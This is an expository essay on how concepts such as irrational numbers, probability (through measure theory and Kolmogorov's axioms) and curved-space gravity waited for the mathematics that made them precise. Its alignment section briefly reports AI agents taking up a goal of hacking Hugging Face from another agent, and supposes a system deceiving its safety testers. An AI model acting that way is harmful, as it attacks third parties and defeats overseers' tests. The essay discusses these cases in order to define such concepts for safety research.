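# How vague concepts wait for the mathematics that makes them precise

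## What it means for a concept to wait for mathematics

People often use a concept long before anyone can define it exactly. Gamblers weighed chances and telegraph engineers compared how much their lines could carry when "probability" and "information" still had only loose or narrow meanings. In several well-known cases, the exact definition came after mathematicians had developed the mathematics it needed, often for another purpose. Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, for example, relies on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann worked out in the nineteenth century. Philosophers discuss such cases as part of the larger question of why mathematics is so useful for describing the world. Some artificial intelligence researchers have a more practical interest in them, because they want exact definitions of agency (roughly, the capacity to act in pursuit of a goal) and deception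 but have not settled on any. The older cases offer some evidence about whether these researchers lack the necessary mathematics or something else.

### Formalization

Formalization means replacing a vague concept with a mathematical definition from which people can prove results. It is a form of explication, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described in 1950 as the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives an easy example with hardly any mathematics. Astronomers had found several bodies that resembled the nine known planets, but they had no binding definition for deciding what to call them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to define a planet as a body that orbits the Sun, is heavy enough for its own gravity to pull it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto was the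 only one of the nine that did not meet this definition.

Carnap wanted the new concept to resemble the old one, to be exact, to be fruitful (people should be able to use it to state laws or prove theorems), and to be as simple as the other three allow. Each is a matter of degree, and resemblance can be reduced to improve the others. Ordinary speakers used to count whales as fish, but biologists stopped doing so because the narrower concept was more useful in biology. A vague concept therefore has no single correct replacement. Two people can formalize the same word for different purposes and both do it well, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* treats as characteristic of Carnap's approach.

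The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a vague concept with a precise one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when it is removed. That seems right for some puzzles but too hasty for others. A theorem about a neater relation also called "deception" will not much reassure someone who worries about being deceived, so a formalizer has to show that the new concept still covers what people cared about.

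Enabling mathematics is the mathematics people need before they can state a given definition, show that it works, or calculate with it. These are separate needs, and people can meet one of them thousands of years before another.

### The diagonal of a square

By Pythagoras's theorem, the diagonal *d* of a square with sides of length 1 satisfies *d*² = 1² + 1² = 2. If fractions are the only numbers available, then no number is the length of the diagonal, because no fraction squared equals 2.

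Suppose some fraction *p*/*q*, in lowest terms, squares to 2. Then *p*² = 2*q*², so *p*² is even. An odd number times itself is odd, so *p* must be even, say *p* = 2*n*. Substituting gives 4*n*² = 2*q*², or *q*² = 2*n*², and by the same reasoning *q* is even. So 2 divides both *p* and *q*, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction is in lowest terms. Casselman points out in *Irrationality Tamed* that Aristotle used this argument to illustrate proof by contradiction.

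People could calculate even without the missing number. A Babylonian clay tablet from around 1800 BCE shows a square with its diagonals, and along one of them a scribe wrote the ratio of diagonal to side in base 60. In decimals it is 1.41421296, while the true value begins 1.41421356. The error is less than one part in two million, far better than anyone could get by measuring a drawing. The scribes had a good notation and a method of approximation, which were enough for calculating the ratio but not for understanding what sort of number they were approximating.

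Greek mathematicians got further without saying what the number was. Euclid's definition of a ratio, "a sort of relation in respect of size", is too vague to prove anything from, but he also had a test, credited to his predecessor Eudoxus, for whether two ratios are equal. The ratio of length *a* to length *b* equals the ratio of *c* to *d* if, for every choice of whole numbers *m* and *n*, *ma* is greater than, equal to or less than *nb* exactly when *mc* is greater than, equal to or less than *nd*, respectively. With this test Euclid could prove theorems about triangles whose sides have no common unit of length. In modern terms, each ratio divides the fractions into those below it, those above it and perhaps one equal to it, and two ratios are equal when they divide the fractions in the same way.

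In *Essays on the Theory of Numbers*, the German mathematician Richard Dedekind dates his definition of continuity to 24 November 1858. He was teaching calculus in Zürich and disliked relying on pictures of a line to prove that a quantity that keeps growing, but never passes some bound, must approach a limit. He wanted a description of continuity that could serve as "the basis for valid deductions". He split all the fractions into two classes, with everything in the lower class smaller than everything in the upper, and called such a split a cut. In one such cut, the upper class contains every positive fraction whose square is more than 2, and the lower class contains all the other fractions. No fraction squares to exactly 2, so the lower class has no largest member and the upper class has no smallest. Dedekind took this cut to define a new number, √2.

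Dedekind's cuts made it possible to state what the length of the diagonal is and to prove things about it. His example was √2 × √3 = √6, which he believed nobody had properly proved before him. Generations of pupils had used the rule, and it had always worked, but a proof needs a definition to start from. With cuts the proof is short, and it is enough to consider positive fractions. The lower class of √2 holds the fractions *a* with *a*² < 2, and that of √3 holds the fractions *b* with *b*² < 3. The natural lower class for their product holds all the fractions *ab*, so the proof must show that these are exactly the fractions whose square is below 6. Every *ab* has a square below 6, since (*ab*)² = *a*²*b*² < 2 × 3. Conversely, take any positive fraction *c* with *c*² < 6. Then *c*²/3 < 2, and since any two positive fractions have the square of a fraction between them, some positive fraction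 *a* satisfies *c*²/3 < *a*² < 2. Let *b* = *c*/*a*. Then *b*² = *c*²/*a*² < 3 and *ab* = *c*, as required.

The diagonal had to wait for Dedekind's construction, even though that construction consists entirely of fractions and the Greeks understood ratios of whole numbers very well. Casselman attributes the delay to their wariness of anything infinite, since a cut treats two endless collections as finished objects that can be used in definitions. He also reports that Dedekind took inspiration from Euclid's treatment, which already had a test that sorts the fractions. Dedekind's further step was to define the number as that sorting. I think the Greeks were missing something of both the idea and the tool, and also lacked a pressing reason to look for a definition. Dedekind had a strong reason, because he wanted the definition for the proofs of calculus.

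### Stating, proving and calculating

The three needs can occur separately in other cases too. The definition "the smallest positive fraction" is easy to state, but nothing satisfies it, because half of any positive fraction is smaller. A definition therefore needs a proof that something satisfies it and behaves as people expect, and that proof may require mathematics that the definition did not. With Newton's law of gravitation, the difficulty is in calculating. The law for two bodies fits on one line, but no comparably simple formula gives the motion of three bodies pulling on one another, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Applicability of Mathematics in Physics* notes.

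In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences*, the physicist Eugene Wigner (1960) ranked two of these uses. When physicists work out the consequences of a law they already have, he wrote, mathematics is "merely serving as a tool". It has a "more sovereign role" when they need it to state the law at all. His example was quantum mechanics, whose basic statements use complex numbers (numbers built with a square root of −1) and are nearly impossible to write without them.

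The ranking makes sense for anyone stuck on a concept. People who cannot calculate exactly can approximate, and people who lack a proof can carry on at their own risk. People who lack a definition may still get good answers in particular cases, as the Babylonian scribes did, but they cannot begin a general proof.

### Which came first

People used the concept of the diagonal before they had the mathematical tool it needed. The mathematics can also exist before anyone has a concept that needs it. Apollonius, a Greek geometer who lived before 200 BCE, proved some 400 theorems about the curves formed when a plane slices a cone, including the ellipse. About 1,800 years later, Johannes Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, and he could look up their properties in Apollonius's work. Sixteenth-century algebraists introduced the square roots of negative numbers to solve cubic equations,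 and physicists found a use for them centuries later.

Physicists do not always need the mathematics first. Wigner observed that they often developed a concept on their own and only then recognized it as one that mathematicians already had. In the 1920s, Werner Heisenberg worked out rules for combining quantum quantities, and Max Born, reading the paper, saw that they were the known rules for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Heisenberg had not needed matrices to get started, though their existence surely saved him and Born a lot of work. Visser (2017), in *The utterly prosaic connection between physics and mathematics*, goes further and argues that there is nothing mysterious about the fit between the two fields. On his account, mathematicians work hardest on what is useful, and scientists advance fastest where the mathematics is good, so each field helps the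 other develop. One can still lag behind the other by decades, and more rarely by centuries.

The dates for probability, gravity and information show lags of that sort.

| Concept | Earlier, narrower version | Mathematics that came first | Formalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Share of equally likely cases (Bernoulli, 1713) | Theory of the sizes of sets (Borel, 1890s; Lebesgue, 1902) | Kolmogorov's axioms, 1933 |
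| Gravity | Newton's law of force (1687) | Geometry of curved spaces (Riemann, 1854); rules for calculating in them (Ricci and Levi-Civita, 1900) | Einstein's general relativity, 1915 |
| Information | Formulas for telegraph signals (Nyquist, 1924; Hartley, 1928) | Chains of dependent random events (Markov, 1906) | Shannon's theory, 1948 |

Each of these concepts already had some content before it was formalized. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, describe how the definition of probability by equally likely cases dominated for 200 years, with working rules for adding and multiplying probabilities. Dates establish only the order of events, so to show that a definition depended on some earlier mathematics, one has to identify the step that fails without it.

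### Why this matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, including systems that people cannot easily check. Vague targets make this harder. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a company that builds a content recommender to benefit its users. Nobody defines "benefit", the engineers measure time spent on the platform instead, and material that leaves people angry or addicted scores well. Agency raises the same difficulty, because the safety of a system that acts on its own depends on its goals and beliefs, and researchers cannot measure those without deciding what they are. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Levine, they got that goal from another AI agent, not a human. A system that deceives its testers could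 also pass their safety tests. To catch this, testers have to decide whether deception means, say, a false statement that the system itself "believes" or a true one chosen to mislead.

*Why Agent Foundations?* argues that rough definitions tend to fail when something powerful searches for their weak points. Its example is an electronic device that leaks a radio signal. The designers make sure that the leak has zero correlation with the secret signal inside, but correlation only detects straight-line trends. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances and the leak is its square, the correlation is exactly zero, yet an eavesdropper who picks up a 0 knows the secret. If the designers had instead required zero *mutual information*, a quantity from Shannon's theory that is zero only when neither signal carries any information about the other, an eavesdropper could learn nothing about the secret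 from that radio signal, though it might still leak some other way, such as through the power cable. The essay grants that people sometimes succeed without such definitions. For example, competition and reputation gave the world decent nails long before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. But it argues that people have also got markets and encryption badly wrong, and that a failure in a powerful AI system may not show until it is too late to try again.

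Who should look for a concept's definition depends on whether the mathematics it needs already exists. Levine thinks that safe AI needs new mathematics and has written an invitation to mathematicians, sorted by field, that asks which theorems deserve the effort. If the tools are missing, that is the right place to spend money and talent. But some concepts have stayed muddled even when the tools were available. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and in 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap solved the problem by noticing that the word had two meanings. Evidence may make a hypothesis probable, or it may only make it more probable than before. A medical test that raises the chance of a rare disease from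 1 to 20 percent confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. Some of Hempel's assumptions suit one meaning and some the other, so nobody has to accept them all at once. This distinction requires only conditional probability, which had been around for two centuries, yet Carnap still mixed up the two meanings in parts of his 1950 book.

More theorems would not have helped much there. They would not have helped the astronomers either, who asked what a planet is because they had found new objects, and answered by choosing among workable definitions. Alignment researchers need someone to draw the right distinction if deception is like confirmation, but if it is like "planet", they need to look at more cases and then choose a definition.

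## Probability and the theory of measure

In the early eighteenth century, Jacob Bernoulli and Abraham de Moivre defined probability by counting equally likely cases. The probability of an event is the number of cases in which it happens divided by the total number of possible cases. A die has six cases and three of them are even, so the probability of an even number is 3/6. The rules for combining probabilities follow by arithmetic. If two events cannot both happen, no case counts towards both, so their probabilities add. The probability that *A* and *B* both happen is the share of cases in which *A* happens, times the share of those cases in which *B* also happens.

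Counting can also settle how a probability changes when someone learns something new. In a puzzle that the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1889, one box holds two gold medals, another holds two silver medals and a third holds one of each, with every medal in its own drawer. Someone picks a box at random, opens one drawer and finds gold. Henri Poincaré worked out the chance that this is the mixed box without any new mathematics, by carefully listing the drawers. Three of the six contain gold, and only one of those three is in the mixed box, so the chance is still 1/3. Counting the two boxes that remain possible, as if they were equally likely, would wrongly give 1/2.

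Listing cases, however carefully, does not give their probabilities when there are infinitely many. For example, a point chosen at random on a line from 0 to 1 has probability zero of landing on any particular spot. Mathematicians instead compared lengths, areas or volumes, a method that, as Shafer and Vovk note, Antoine-Augustin Cournot explained in a treatise of 1843. This works well for a target with a clear outline. It helps much less in finding the probability that the point will be a fraction, because fractions and irrational numbers are mixed together everywhere on the line, and neither set has a length in the ordinary sense. Infinite series of coin tosses are also difficult, since each particular series has probability zero. The rule for conditional probability fails too when *A* has probability zero, because it divides the probability that *A* and *B* both happen by the probability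 of *A*, which gives 0/0.

### Measuring scattered sets

Late in the nineteenth century, Giuseppe Peano and Camille Jordan measured complicated sets by approximating them with a finite number of intervals, from outside and from inside. This fails for the fractions between 0 and 1 because the two estimates disagree. Any finite number of intervals that cover all the fractions have a total length of at least 1, but no interval contains only fractions, so the inside estimate is 0. Émile Borel allowed an endless list of intervals instead. The fractions can be listed as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, and each can be covered by an interval half as long as the one before. If the first interval has length 1/20, the total length is 1/10. Starting with a shorter interval makes the total as small as we like, so the set of fractions has length 0.

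*The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2018) traces this idea to Borel's 1894 doctoral dissertation, which was about infinite sums of complex numbers rather than probability. Borel found that the points of a certain curve where the sums do not settle on any value fit inside intervals of arbitrarily small total length. In 1898 he published a general theory of measure. A measure is a rule that assigns sizes to sets, generalizing length, area and volume. Borel's is countably additive, which means that the combined size of an endless list of non-overlapping sets is the sum of their sizes. In 1905 he pointed out that a point chosen at random between 0 and 1 is therefore irrational with probability one, as Poincaré had suspected.

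In 1901, Henri Lebesgue announced a new theory of integration based on Borel's measure. An integral is roughly a total, or an average, of a function's values. The usual method cuts the line into short pieces and takes a value from each. Lebesgue grouped the points where the function has nearly the same value, multiplied that value by the measure of the group, and added up the results. Consider the function on the interval from 0 to 1 that equals 1 at every fraction and 0 everywhere else. Every short piece of the interval contains points of both kinds, so the usual method gives no definite answer, but Lebesgue's gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. People calculate the average winnings in a game the same way, by multiplying each prize by its probability and adding the results. Lebesgue's integral could therefore serve as a general definition of an expected value.

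Other mathematicians then separated measure from geometry. In 1913 Johann Radon replaced length and volume with any countably additive rule, so that some parts of a space could count for more than others, just as some values of a random quantity are more likely than others. In 1915 Maurice Fréchet observed that much of Radon's reasoning applied to sets of functions, or of anything else, as well as to sets of points in ordinary space. This opened the way to random objects of every kind. Percy Daniell, in articles from 1918 to 1920, started with averages of simple functions instead of sizes of sets and extended these averages to more complicated functions. His method proved especially good for random curves. In 1930 Otton Nikodym generalized a theorem about densities, which Lebesgue and Radon had proved for ordinary spaces, to Fréchet's setting. The generalized theorem made a general definition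 of conditional probability possible.

### Kolmogorov's six axioms

David Hilbert had asked for axioms for probability in 1900, as part of the sixth problem on his famous list. Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, gave the answer that became standard. The book is a translation of the short German monograph, often called the *Grundbegriffe* ("basic concepts"), that Andrei Kolmogorov wrote in 1932 and 1933, at the age of 29. It starts with a set *E* of possible outcomes and a collection *F* of subsets of *E*, which are the events. For two coin tosses, *E* has four outcomes (HH, HT, TH and TT), and the event "both tosses agree" is the subset containing HH and TT. The axioms are:

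1. If *A* and *B* are in *F*, then so are "*A* or *B*", "*A* and *B*", and "*A* but not *B*".
2. *F* contains *E* itself.
3. Each event *A* in *F* has a number P(*A*), at least zero, as its probability.
4. P(*E*) = 1.
5. If *A* and *B* have no outcome in common, then P(*A* or *B*) = P(*A*) + P(*B*).
6. If each event in an endless sequence *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃, … contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(*A*ₙ) tends to 0.

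The first five axioms are enough whenever there are finitely many events. If each outcome has a weight of at least zero, the weights add up to 1, and the probability of an event is the sum of the weights of its outcomes, then all five axioms hold. Equal weights give the classical definition, and unequal weights cover a loaded die, which the classical definition handles only awkwardly.

The sixth axiom holds automatically when there are only finitely many events. A shrinking sequence of these events must eventually stop changing. The event it stops at is contained in every event in the sequence, so by assumption it is empty and its probability is 0.

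With infinitely many events, the sixth axiom is a real addition, and it amounts to countable additivity. Suppose that *A* consists of an endless list of non-overlapping events *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃, …, and let *R*ₙ be everything that remains of *A* after the first *n* of them. Applying the fifth axiom *n* times gives

P(*A*) = P(*A*₁) + … + P(*A*ₙ) + P(*R*ₙ).

The remainders *R*ₙ shrink, and no outcome belongs to all of them. An outcome in *A*₇, for example, drops out at the seventh step. By the sixth axiom, P(*R*ₙ) tends to 0, so P(*A*) = P(*A*₁) + P(*A*₂) + ⋯.

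*The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) proves that the first five axioms allow an event to have probability zero on each trial and yet be certain to happen eventually. For any number of trials fixed in advance, this model makes the same predictions as one in which the event never happens. Countable additivity rules out this model, because it implies that the probability of the event ever happening is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0.

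Kolmogorov had no empirical evidence for the sixth axiom. He derived the others informally from the behaviour of frequencies in repeated experiments, but he pointed out that describing a real experiment requires only finitely many events. "We limit ourselves, arbitrarily, to only those models which satisfy Axiom VI," he wrote. He defended the restriction because it had proved useful in all sorts of research, so in Carnap's terms he chose it for its fruitfulness.

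### The share of heads in an endless series of tosses

A fair coin tossed *n* times has 2ⁿ equally likely results. Counting them shows that the share of heads differs from one half by more than ε with probability at most 1/(4*n*ε²), which is 1 in 400 for a million tosses and ε = 0.01. Bernoulli proved a theorem of this kind, now called the law of large numbers, which requires only the classical definition of probability.

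Borel stated in 1909 that in an endless series of coin tosses, the share of heads tends to one half with probability one. This is stronger than Bernoulli's theorem, which shows only that the share is unlikely to be far from one half after any one large number of tosses. A typical series might still stray from one half again and again forever, at rarer and rarer moments. No finite number of tosses can decide whether the share tends to one half, because later tosses can always move it closer or further away. The event is a set of endless series, so its probability has to come from a measure on endless series.

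Lebesgue's measure of length turns out to provide one. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and read the series as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. The series that begin with heads fill the half of the line from 1/2 to 1, and those that begin with heads and then tails fill the quarter from 1/2 to 3/4. In general, a given pattern of *n* opening tosses corresponds to an interval of length 1/2ⁿ, which is exactly its probability. (A few numbers, such as 1/2, have two binary expansions, but like the fractions they take up no length.)

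For any fixed ε > 0, the chance that the share is more than ε away from one half at some point after the *N*th toss is at most the sum of the separate chances for tosses *N* + 1, *N* + 2 and so on. The bound 1/(4*n*ε²) is too weak here, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. A finer calculation gives the bound 3/(16*n*²ε⁴), and adding this up over all the tosses after the *N*th gives less than 3/(16*N*ε⁴). For ε = 0.1 and a million tosses, that is below 1 in 500. This bound tends to 0 as *N* grows, so the share strays by more than ε infinitely often with probability zero. The same holds for ε = 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on, and an endless list of events of probability zero has probability zero in total. The proof uses countable additivity twice, first to add up the chances over all later tosses and then to combine the events for all these values of ε.

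Borel's proof had gaps. He said that measure theory could establish the result, but he avoided using it because he did not want to assume countable additivity for probabilities. He also doubted that anyone can choose a real number at random when most real numbers cannot be individually defined. Georg Faber in 1910 and Felix Hausdorff in 1914 gave rigorous proofs using measures. In 1923 Hugo Steinhaus stated axioms for an endless sequence of coin tosses and showed that they describe the same mathematical structure as length on the line from 0 to 1.

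Mathematicians can state such theorems without a measure on endless series. Shafer and Vovk report that Kolmogorov, in a paper dated December 1926, defined the probability that an infinite sum converges as a limit of a limit of a limit of ordinary probabilities, each involving only finitely many terms. One could treat the share of heads the same way. But every new kind of event would then require another definition and another check that the familiar rules still apply, whereas with a countably additive measure one check covers them all.

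### A random point on a great circle

Suppose a point lands at random on a globe, with equal areas equally likely, and someone learns that it lies on the great circle made up of the Greenwich and 180° meridians. What is the chance that it is within 30° of the equator? On that circle, 120 of the 360 degrees are that close, which suggests 1/3. But half of the globe's surface lies between 30° north and 30° south. All the great circles through the poles are alike, so learning which one the point is on should not change the chance, and the answer should be 1/2.

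In 1889 Bertrand posed a version of the problem with a much larger discrepancy. He asked for the probability that two random points on a sphere are less than 10 minutes of arc (a sixth of a degree) apart. Comparing areas gives about 2 in a million. Drawing the great circle through both points and comparing arcs gives 2/2160, more than 400 times as large. Bertrand thought the question was ill posed, because nobody had said precisely what choosing points at random meant.

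Borel answered in 1909 that the area calculation is correct, and explained the error in using arcs. A circle has no area, so the chance of landing exactly on it is zero, and one has to treat it as a very thin strip. If the strip is a bundle of neighbouring great circles through the first point, it is widest 90° from that point and narrows to nothing at the point itself, so the second point is more likely to land far away than nearby. On the globe, a bundle of circles through the poles is likewise widest at the equator and gives a probability of 1/2, while a strip of constant width around the Greenwich circle gives 1/3.

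Kolmogorov made the choice of strip part of the definition. He used what is now called the Radon–Nikodym theorem. If P and Q are measures on the same sets, and Q is zero on every set where P is zero, the theorem guarantees a function *f* whose integral over any set *A* with respect to P is Q(*A*). If P were the volume of each part of a rock and Q its mass, *f* would be the density at each point.

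To apply this to the globe, divide the surface into the great circles through the poles. For any collection *A* of these circles, let P(*A*) be the probability that the point lies on one of them, and let Q(*A*) be the probability that it also lies within 30° of the equator. Q can never exceed P, so the theorem supplies a function *f* whose value for each circle is the conditional probability. Q(*A*) is always half of P(*A*), so *f* is 1/2 for every circle. If the surface is instead divided into the Greenwich circle and the smaller circles parallel to it, the theorem gives a different function, which varies smoothly from circle to circle and is 1/3 on the Greenwich circle. Both answers are correct because they are for different ways of dividing the globe.

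The theorem determines *f* only up to exceptions of total probability zero, so one could change its value on any single circle and the theorem would still hold. This is why Kolmogorov held that conditioning on an event of probability zero makes sense only if the event belongs to a family of alternatives. The versions Lebesgue and Radon had already proved would have been enough for the globe, but Kolmogorov needed Nikodym's because he wanted a definition that worked for any set of possible outcomes.

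Kolmogorov's definition is looser than Borel's explanation in one respect: it doesn't require an account of how someone would measure the position of the point. Borel wanted one because any real measurement leaves a strip of some width. In 1959 Paul Lévy gave an example of what can happen without it. Suppose a number *X* is chosen at random between 0 and 1, and numbers are grouped together when they differ by fractions. Each group is so sparse that it has length zero. Yet Kolmogorov's definition implies that, given the group containing *X*, *X* is still spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it has probability zero of being in the group it is known to be in. Shafer and Vovk side with Borel and Lévy, who would reject the question of how *X* is distributed given its group, because no measurement could have such a group as its result.

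### Whether probability had to wait

In his preface, Kolmogorov writes that finding a natural place for probability within modern mathematics was "rather hopeless" before Lebesgue, and he credits Fréchet with then freeing measure from geometry. By this account, the mathematics was ready in 1915 and the axioms followed 18 years later. At a colloquium in Geneva in 1937, Fréchet put the date earlier, maintaining that all the elements had come together in 1909, when Borel brought countable additivity into probability. Kolmogorov's achievement was to collect them and take responsibility for saying that nothing more was needed.

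The mathematics behind Kolmogorov's 1933 book on the foundations of probability became available at different times. In an essay dated January 1927, he had already sketched an abstract theory of measure with probability as a special case. Many years later, he said that the essay lacked only the general treatment of conditional probability and the theory of probabilities for infinitely many quantities at once. The general definition of conditional probability had to wait for a theorem that Nikodym published in 1930. The mathematics for infinitely many quantities had essentially been in print since 1919, in an article by Daniell that Kolmogorov did not cite and may not have known, but someone still had to connect it to probability.

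Mathematicians also had a general theory of measures on sets of functions for some years before they had an interesting measure to use it on. Fréchet meant his general integral of 1915 for sets of functions, and probability was about the only thing anyone could imagine spreading over such a set, since one cannot spread mass or electric charge over it. He had little chance to develop the idea at the time, because he spent about two and a half years of the First World War at or near the front. Theophil Hildebrandt surveyed the new definitions of the integral at a symposium in Chicago in April 1917. Hildebrandt (1917), in *On Integrals Related to and Extensions of the Lebesgue Integrals*, complained that the known examples of Fréchet's integral were trivial, as they reduced to infinite sums or to ordinary integrals in finitely many dimensions.

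Norbert Wiener found one in Brownian motion, the jittery movement of pollen grains in water. Albert Einstein and others had modelled it as a path whose changes over separate stretches of time are independent and follow the bell curve. Wiener wanted averages over all possible paths. He started with quantities that depend on the path at only finitely many moments, such as the distance travelled between noon and one o'clock, because the bell curve gives their averages directly. He then used Daniell's method to extend these averages to quantities that depend on the entire path. By 1923 he could prove that the path is continuous with probability one, and that the probability of it having a definite speed at every moment is zero. Daniell had worked on the same problem in 1921, but almost nobody noticed his article until a historian came across it in 1973.

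Wiener gave a rigorous account of a random process ten years before probability had its standard axioms. He could do this without a general definition of probability because functional analysis, the study of spaces of functions, already had rigorous methods, and he needed only to assign averages to particular functions. He treated whether to call the results probabilities as a practical matter. He did need Daniell's integral, which Daniell had introduced in 1918, only a year before Wiener submitted his first article on it.

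The 1933 book's contribution was partly a choice of terminology. In 1922 the statistician Evgeny Slutsky had proposed removing equally likely cases from the mathematical theory and starting with any numbers that add up correctly when a case splits into smaller ones. Because he thought such a theory was no longer about probability in particular, he suggested calling the numbers "valences". Kolmogorov kept the abstract theory and called it probability, which Shafer and Vovk consider the book's most original move. A reviewer for the Mathematical Association of America thinks Kolmogorov probably understated in his preface how much was new. Slutsky's step required no mathematics later than Bernoulli's, so someone could have taken it long before 1922.

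Other mathematicians were slow to use the axioms. Mark Kac looked at the book as a student in Lwów in the 1930s and "was frightened away by its abstractness". Harald Cramér adopted the axioms in a 1937 textbook but did not use the new treatment of conditional probability, which he did not need for statistics. The older methods were good enough for most of the problems people were working on in 1933, and the framework became dominant only after the Second World War.

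### Foundations that use other mathematics

Several mathematicians built probability on something other than measures. In 1917 Sergei Bernstein started with judgements about which propositions are equally likely. By one of his main axioms, if *A* is as likely as *A*₁ and *B* is as likely as *B*₁, and if *A* and *B* cannot happen together and neither can *A*₁ and *B*₁, then "*A* or *B*" is as likely as "*A*₁ or *B*₁". It follows that any two events made up of *m* out of *n* equally likely alternatives are equally likely, and *m*/*n* is the natural choice for their probability. The finite part of this theory needs only school algebra. Bernstein published it in Russian, and no English summary appeared until 1974.

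In 1919, Richard von Mises wanted to define probability by frequency. His basic object was the collective, an endless sequence of results in which the share of each result tends to a limit. The limit must also stay the same if someone picks out part of the sequence without knowing what comes next. The sequence heads, tails, repeated forever, has the right share of heads but is not a collective, because picking every second toss, starting with the first, gives only heads. Von Mises had trouble saying which ways of picking are allowed. If any subset of tosses will do, one can pick just the heads, and no collectives exist. Abraham Wald, in the later 1930s, and Alonzo Church, in 1940, made the idea rigorous. Church allowed only selections that a mechanical procedure could carry out, a notion that logicians had made precise in the 1930s for their own purposes. Von Mises's definition is therefore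 a much stronger example of a concept waiting for mathematics than anything in Kolmogorov's first five axioms.

By then the French mathematician Jean Ville had found a flaw. He described a sequence that meets von Mises's conditions even though heads never fall behind tails, which has probability zero in ordinary probability theory. Vovk, in *History of probability*, notes that such examples led Ville to introduce martingales, originally a way to describe betting systems. A gambler who always stakes the same amount and chooses only when to bet cannot exploit the sequence, but one who also varies the stakes can.

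Bruno de Finetti took probability to be a person's degree of belief, revealed by the prices at which they would buy or sell bets. Suppose that *A* and *B* cannot both happen, and that three tickets each pay 100 cents, the first if *A* happens, the second if *B* happens and the third if either happens. Someone values the first two at 30 cents each and the third at 70. An opponent can buy the first two from them for 60 cents and sell them the third for 70. The payouts always cancel, so the opponent keeps 10 cents whatever happens. Avoiding such losses requires probabilities to add, and the argument uses only arithmetic. De Finetti saw no reason to extend the requirement to infinite lists of events, and debated the point with Fréchet in 1930. Someone who regards every whole number as equally likely to come up must give each one probability zero, although one of them is certain to come up. Kolmogorov's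 sixth axiom rules out that opinion, but de Finetti thought that people should be free to hold it.

In 2001, Shafer and Vovk developed Ville's idea into game-theoretic probability. To prove that an event has probability zero, one describes a betting strategy that never puts the gambler in debt and makes them infinitely rich if the event happens. Suppose that, in the endless series of coin tosses, the gambler always bets a tenth of their money on heads at even odds. Each head multiplies the money by 1.1 and each tail by 0.9. If 600 of the first 1,000 tosses are heads, the gambler has 1.1⁶⁰⁰ × 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about 3.4 million, times the original sum. If the share of heads keeps returning to 60 percent or more, the gains have no limit. To cover smaller deviations, and deviations towards tails, the gambler divides the starting money among an endless list of similar strategies, with half for the first,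 a quarter for the second and so on. This proves Borel's theorem without using a measure on endless series.

Measure theory was therefore one of several ways to make the concept of probability precise, and for finite problems it was not the most direct. Its advantage was that mathematicians already had a large theory of integration, whose theorems they could apply to probability almost word for word. Measure theory did not settle what probabilities mean. Kolmogorov thought of them as long-run frequencies, as von Mises did, but the axioms hold equally well for degrees of belief.

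### What the axioms left unfinished

Kolmogorov's treatment of conditional probability deals with one event at a time. For each event, the Radon–Nikodym theorem gives a function that is unique apart from exceptions of total probability zero. Someone who learns the value of a quantity usually wants new probabilities for all events together that obey the axioms. If the events could be put on a list, even an endless one, the exceptions would still have total probability zero, but most collections of events are too large to list. In 1948 Jean Dieudonné gave an example in which no choice of the functions together forms a measure. Boris Gnedenko and Kolmogorov in 1949, and David Blackwell in 1956, found conditions on the set of outcomes that exclude such cases and partly restore the geometry that Fréchet had removed.

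Random paths in continuous time caused more trouble. Kolmogorov proved that if the probabilities specified for a particle's positions at every finite set of moments are consistent with one another, then exactly one measure on the set of all conceivable paths matches them. But this measure covers only events that depend on a list of moments, even an endless one, and no list can include every moment in an hour. "The path always stays below a given height" and "the path is continuous" both depend on every moment, so they have no probability under this construction. Kolmogorov noticed the problem and advised readers to restate their questions, where possible, in terms of a list of quantities.

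In this respect the general theory of 1933 could do less than Wiener had done for one process in 1923. Joseph Doob worked out how to construct suitable sets of paths, and the events on them, for random processes in general. Ville, Wolfgang Doeblin and other younger mathematicians in Paris also spent much of the late 1930s on the problem, and Doob published the full treatment in *Stochastic Processes* in 1953.

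## General relativity and curved geometry

When Albert Einstein began working on gravity in 1907, he did not yet know that he needed a geometry that had been in print for nearly forty years. His difficulty was that Newton's law of gravity conflicted with special relativity, which he had published in 1905. In Newton's law, the pull between two bodies depends on how far apart they are at the same instant, but under special relativity, observers who move relative to one another disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant, and no influence travels faster than light.

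### Gravity and acceleration

Someone in a closed cabin accelerating through empty space at 9.8 metres per second every second would feel their usual weight, and a ball they dropped would hit the floor as it does on Earth. In 1907 Einstein assumed that no experiment inside the cabin could distinguish acceleration from gravity. This gave him a way to study gravity, because he already knew how to calculate the effects of acceleration. A ray of light crossing the cabin would curve towards the floor, so gravity should bend light too. In 1911 he realized that astronomers might see this during an eclipse, in starlight passing close to the Sun.

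If gravity bends light, the speed of light must vary from place to place. Sauer (2013), in *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity*, traces how Einstein built a theory on this idea in early 1912, using a single function *c* for both the speed of light and the gravitational potential. Within weeks he had to correct his equation for *c* because the first version violated the conservation of energy and momentum. The corrected equation included the energy of the gravitational field as a source of gravity, so the fields of two bodies no longer added up.

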